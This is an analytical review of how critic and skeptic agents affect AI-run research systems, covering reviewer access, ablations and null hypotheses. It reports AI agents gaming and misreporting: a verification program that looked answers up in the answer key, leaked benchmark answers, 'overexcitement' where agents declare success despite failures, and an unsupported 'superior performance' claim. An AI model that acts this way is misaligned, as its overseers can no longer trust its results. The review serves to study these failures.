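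Liu and colleagues observed different styles of research. Some agents kept refining one idea, others moved between topics, and some never collaborated. These styles can't be traced to temperament alone, because the agents also had different expertise and no group consisted of agents with identical profiles. A fuller experiment would run four teams, one for each combination of mixed or identical temperaments with or without a shared archive, and give every team the same mix of expertise.

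### What scientists think of the ideas

Much of this evidence relies on a language model to judge quality. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges against human experts. The researchers had 26 models propose hypotheses based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part gave 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

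Three AI judges rated the same ideas, with and without a persona based on the scientist's own ideas. The persona usually brought the ratings slightly closer to the scientist's, but the correlation never exceeded 0.35. For the best judge, which could search the literature, the persona made no significant difference overall and sometimes made novelty ratings less accurate. The AI ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Small gaps in model-judged quality, like the one between students and experts in Chen and colleagues' work, are therefore weak evidence of which ideas scientists would prefer.

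Direct comparisons, which Ueda and colleagues used, worked somewhat better. When Bao and colleagues asked the AI judges which of two ideas was better, the judges agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This agreement is still weak, but human experts don't agree much either. Pairs of reviewers at academic conferences ranked two papers in the same order 61% of the time.

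When scientists rated ideas, an idea's apparent likelihood of being true affected their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. They were also biased toward ideas that resembled their own. A team that selects ideas by expert approval may therefore discard many of the unusual ideas an exploratory agent contributes.

A skeptic might fill a gap by proposing *null hypotheses*, which state that there is no effect, difference or relationship. The survey also found that the scientists seldom proposed them in their papers, and that all 26 models proposed them even less often, including reasoning models, which otherwise explored a wider range of ideas than ordinary models. Bao and colleagues suspect the models learned this from the scientific literature, where positive results are much more common than null ones.

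A skeptic would naturally propose null hypotheses, but Bao and colleagues didn't test this because they gave personas only to the judges. An easy test would be to give a skeptic and a neutral agent the same papers and count the null hypotheses each proposes. The experiment should also include a second neutral agent told to add one null hypothesis to every list, since that instruction might supply the missing null hypotheses without a skeptic.

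## Skeptics and reviewers in working AI research systems

Several AI systems now take research from a question to a finished paper, and most of them assign at least one agent to find fault. How much this critic can contribute depends on what it can see, run and stop. Measuring its actual contribution requires removing it and checking whether the research gets worse.

### A dispute that becomes an experiment

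BLAZE, from August 2026, is the system closest to a team of contrasting temperaments, since it has both a skeptic and a methodologist. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* describes how they discuss an idea with four other agents (a principal investigator, a domain expert, a reviewer and an editor):

1. Each agent assesses the idea alone and supports its arguments with literature, data, methods or experimental records.
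2. The skeptic, reviewer and editor argue against the idea. An objection must name the specific claim, evidence or part of the plan that it challenges, and should cite counterevidence or propose an experiment.
3. The agents revise the idea.
4. If the existing evidence can't settle a disagreement, the methodologist and an experiment agent turn it into variables, controls and a test for which the two sides expect different results.
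5. The principal investigator or a human decides what happens next. The discussion continues only if another round is likely to produce new evidence or a question that a test could answer.

The paper illustrates this with an idea for detecting objects in images taken under different lighting. The first version enhanced the images before looking for objects. Reviewers objected that one kind of enhancement might not suit both dim images and images with glare. The second version adapted the detector to the lighting instead. The third was a plan to compare that detector with existing methods on images sorted by lighting, so the agents could test how well it handled glare rather than argue about it.

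The skeptic takes part in the discussion, and other agents later write and run the code. It can't veto an idea on its own, but it cross-checks the idea's scores on six criteria, including novelty, feasibility and whether evidence could refute the idea. An idea that scores low on any one of them goes back.

There is little evidence that this works. In a study of ice shelves, BLAZE tested three candidate methods, dropped two after negative results and kept one that flags unreliable solutions. An automatic check of the draft against the records blocked a sentence claiming "superior performance" for this method, because the result came from 36 runs at one setting and several robustness tests were unfinished. The correction was useful, but the skeptic had no part in it.

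The paper also compares the saved files of BLAZE and three other systems. In a single assessment, GPT-5 Codex scored BLAZE highest on three of four criteria and the rival system ARIS highest on the fourth, evidence management. One AI model's rating of saved files can't show that the research is more reliable, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. The paper also describes a planned trial with 50 students, which had not begun, to test whether AI feedback helps human reviewers find major problems. It reports no test of BLAZE without its skeptic or methodologist.

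### A successful measurement ruled inconclusive

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where criticism visibly affected the research. Its AI agents studied defects in diamond whose spins respond to microwave pulses and can be read from the light the defects emit. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits, while the agents chose the question, worked out the theory and ran the experiment. The agents ran on several models, with GPT-6 as principal investigator, Claude Fable 5 as experimentalist and Claude Opus 5 as manager.

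The principal investigator could reject every proposal, and over about 30 hours it rejected 75. The agents writing proposals worked separately and kept returning to the same few ideas, which accounted for 52 of 56 early proposals. After the manager banned those ideas, the next nine proposals covered seven new directions. As in ASCollab, agents explored more widely once they knew what others had tried.

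The remaining question was how many calibration measurements the agents would need to predict the response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses. The principal investigator proved that the answer is *L*² + 1, which is ten for three pulses. To test this law, the agents planned to predict four unmeasured responses from calibration measurements. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation between the measurements would have predicted the same four responses, so a correct prediction would not have favored the law. The manager then proposed a redesign in which the law predicted a specific contrast among the four responses and interpolation predicted no contrast.

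Before the agents collected any data, the principal investigator set ten accuracy criteria, several controls and a rule for the verdict. If any control failed, the result would count as inconclusive, no matter how well it matched the prediction.

The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two controls failed. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should leave the signal unchanged, but in this run the signal seemed to change. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. Two programs with different phase shifts had alternated every ten minutes, so each had sampled different parts of the drift. The agents had introduced this weakness themselves when the manager and the principal investigator replaced the original plan's randomized 66-second cycles with ten-minute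 blocks.

The principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive. The phase controls failed again in a short trial with 30-second turns, but passed in a second trial that switched phases within a single program. The agents then made a new six-hour measurement in randomized order, which met all ten of the unchanged acceptance criteria and passed every control. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot. The law had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation had predicted zero.

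The verdict on the first run didn't require a skeptical temperament, because an enthusiast following the same rule would have reached it too. It depended on the controls and on fixing the rule in advance. Rejecting the first design is better evidence of critical judgment, since no rule required the principal investigator to notice that interpolation would work as well. But this was only one investigation, and there was no team without a critic to compare it with.

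Some of the laboratory's critics could see little of the evidence. The final reviewers read only the manuscript, not the code or data. Even the principal investigator judged the measurements from written reports, because the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer. None of them could have found the drift without the control measurements.

### Reviewers who read and reviewers who run code

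A much larger experiment compared critics with different access. *A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint site alphaXiv, reported it in a preprint on November 19, 2026, and Maier (2026) summarizes the findings in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People provided computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

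In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected mistakes in their claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Bao and colleagues had found that models seldom propose null hypotheses, but these agents readily reported negative results. Other agents cited those results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. A shared rule like this may therefore supply some of the caution a designer would otherwise seek from a skeptic.

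In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for about four cents each. Its referees read only the submitted text. In one test, they received 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions that disclosed the limitation. They objected to the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. If a draft has a 50% chance of being flawed, an objection from such a referee raises that chance to only 52%. The exact figure is uncertain with 16 pairs, but the referees plainly had trouble telling a hidden flaw from a disclosed one.

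Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the journal's editor, also an agent, examined the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each one. In one case, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

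The text-only referees were still useful as a source of suspicions. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the paper's data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor would therefore have needed to test the major criticisms rather than accept or ignore them all.

Running code has limits too. Agents that recomputed main findings from saved output reproduced every claim they tested, but a correct number can still be misinterpreted. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. A skeptic might make this mistake especially often because it expects null results. Other agents mistook technical faults for discoveries, and one plotted thousands of usage-limit errors as a "collapse" in a model's ability to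 improve itself.

The society produced few new ideas. Maier reports a comparison of 125 of its studies on continual learning (how models learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human-written papers from major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A new fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the conferences had selected the human papers, while the agents' studies had passed no similar filter. But selection probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

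Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. This finding is based on two Gemini models' ratings of 202 agent studies and 202 similar human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the models scored the agents about two points higher for rigor and 0.4 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The models also judged the papers from text alone, a method that had worked poorly for the journal's referees.

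### Taking the critics away

In *AutoScientists* (May 2026), Gao, Fang and Zitnik removed their system's sources of criticism one at a time, which few designers of such systems have done. The system used nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to improve machine-learning programs. Three analysts proposed experiments and the other six agents ran them. Before an experiment used any computing time, other agents could criticize the proposal in a shared forum. Every agent could see the results so far, the best program and a list of dead ends. If an improvement was small enough to be chance, the agents had to repeat the experiment with a different random seed before adopting the change.

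In one test, Gao and colleagues removed the comments on proposals and results. In another, they removed the comments and the shared records, so every agent worked alone. The number of experiments stayed the same.

| Task | Full system | No comments | No comments or shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
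| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task. Without the comments, its performance dropped most on the blood-protein task, from the 80th to the 30th percentile of a public leaderboard. Without either the comments or the shared records, it did very badly at predicting cell communication.

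On the two drug tasks, however, agents that had records but no comments did worse than agents that had neither. This may be because shared results lead agents to crowd around an early success unless one of them argues for trying something else. Maier reports a similar effect in the society of 936 agents, where showing agents one another's scores made them gather around an early leader. The difference may also be due to chance, since Gao and colleagues give no error bars for these tests.

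Agents also used the comment threads to share near misses and ideas from other teams, so removing the threads took away information as well as criticism. None of the agents had a skeptical persona. The other removal tests suggest that criticism was only one of several useful parts of the system. On the heart-channel task, removing the analysts gave the worst result (0.738), and assigning agents to fixed teams hurt language-model training as much as making them work alone.

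The full system reached an average percentile of 74.4 on 24 biomedical tasks, compared with 66.1 for a single agent that ran the same amount of experimental computation. But the full system used more tokens, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent using the same number of tokens.

Google's Co-Scientist, an earlier design, proposes hypotheses for people to test. One agent reviews the hypotheses, another ranks them in a tournament, and a third revises them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the parts separately. Giving the reviewing agent search tools kept the system from inventing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. Telling the ranking agent to stage a scientific debate improved its rankings and made them depend less on the order in which it read the hypotheses.

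Some of Co-Scientist's proposals have succeeded in the laboratory, including new uses for existing drugs against leukemia cells and treatment targets for liver scarring. Its explanation of how certain genetic elements spread among bacteria matched a discovery researchers had made but not yet published. Experts slightly preferred its output to that of three single models on 11 research problems, giving it an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 2.5.

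The Virtual Lab had a "scientific critic" whose only job was to examine assumptions and find errors. It worked with a principal investigator and several specialists, and people wrote only about 1% of the text, according to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. The team designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) reports that laboratory tests confirmed that two of them bound better to recent variants. Because this success came from the whole system, we can't infer from it what the critic added.

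### A skeptical manner and an independent check

A critic can contribute a *skeptical manner* and an *independent check*, which are easy to confuse. A critic with a skeptical manner begins with doubt and demands strong evidence. An independent check adds evidence that the original agent didn't supply, for instance by running the code, looking up a source or making a control measurement. An agent doesn't have to be skeptical to run such a check, but it needs access to more than the manuscript.

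Most of the evidence from working systems favors checks. Control measurements revealed the drift in the diamond experiment, and the journal's editor read the code and found problems that its referees could miss in the text. Co-Scientist's reviewing agent improved when it could search. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI was better only at this.

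The evidence that a skeptical manner helps is indirect. Co-Scientist's debate prompt added no new facts, so its benefit must have come from how the agent argued. The comments in AutoScientists probably helped partly in the same way. But a debate compares two hypotheses and needn't be skeptical of either, and neither experiment compared a skeptic with a neutral critic.

The guest editor's scripts are the best evidence for combining referees' doubts with tests. The editor used the doubts to decide what to test, and the tests showed which objections were right. We still don't know whether referees told to be skeptical would have raised more correct objections or simply more objections.

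A reviewer is also less independent when it shares the assumptions of the agents it checks. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, summarizes Yue Shen's account of a protein-design competition that Shen's team entered with separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review the work. The reviewer helped, but it could miss errors because of these shared assumptions. Many agents in the society of 936 also ran on related models and had the same blind spots.

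An experiment could separate the effect of a skeptical manner from that of checking by comparing neutral and skeptical reviewers, each with and without the ability to run code. All would review the same flawed papers and corrected versions, like the journal's 16 pairs. If skepticism itself helps, skeptical reviewers should distinguish flawed papers from corrected ones better than neutral reviewers with the same tools. Objecting more often to both would show only a lower threshold for complaint.

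### Who decides to run the check

A defender of mixed temperaments can reply that somebody has to want to run a check. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes giving AI agents four research ideas, three of which failed. It lists six recurring problems, including "overexcitement", in which an agent declares success despite obvious failures. Such an agent may not check its results even when it has the tools to do so.

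Suppose a check catches 90% of serious errors. If a neutral agent runs it on 30% of its results and a skeptic on 80%, the neutral agent catches 27% of the errors and the skeptic 72%. Temperament matters a great deal here, but only because it changes how often the agent runs the check. If the designer makes the check compulsory, either agent catches 90%.

Compulsory checks also protect against selective doubt. The opposed agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues looked for confounders when a result went against their beliefs. A skeptic may likewise examine positive findings much more closely than null ones. The diamond laboratory's rule applied to every run, including one that had confirmed the principal investigator's own theory.

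A designer can't make every check compulsory, because some take too many resources to run on every result and others haven't been thought of yet. A skeptic could help by deciding which results deserve a resource-intensive test, or by thinking of controls that nobody had listed. Good controls don't have to anticipate the exact fault. The controls in the diamond experiment tested whether the signal changed when, according to theory, it shouldn't, and they revealed a problem that a light switch made worse.
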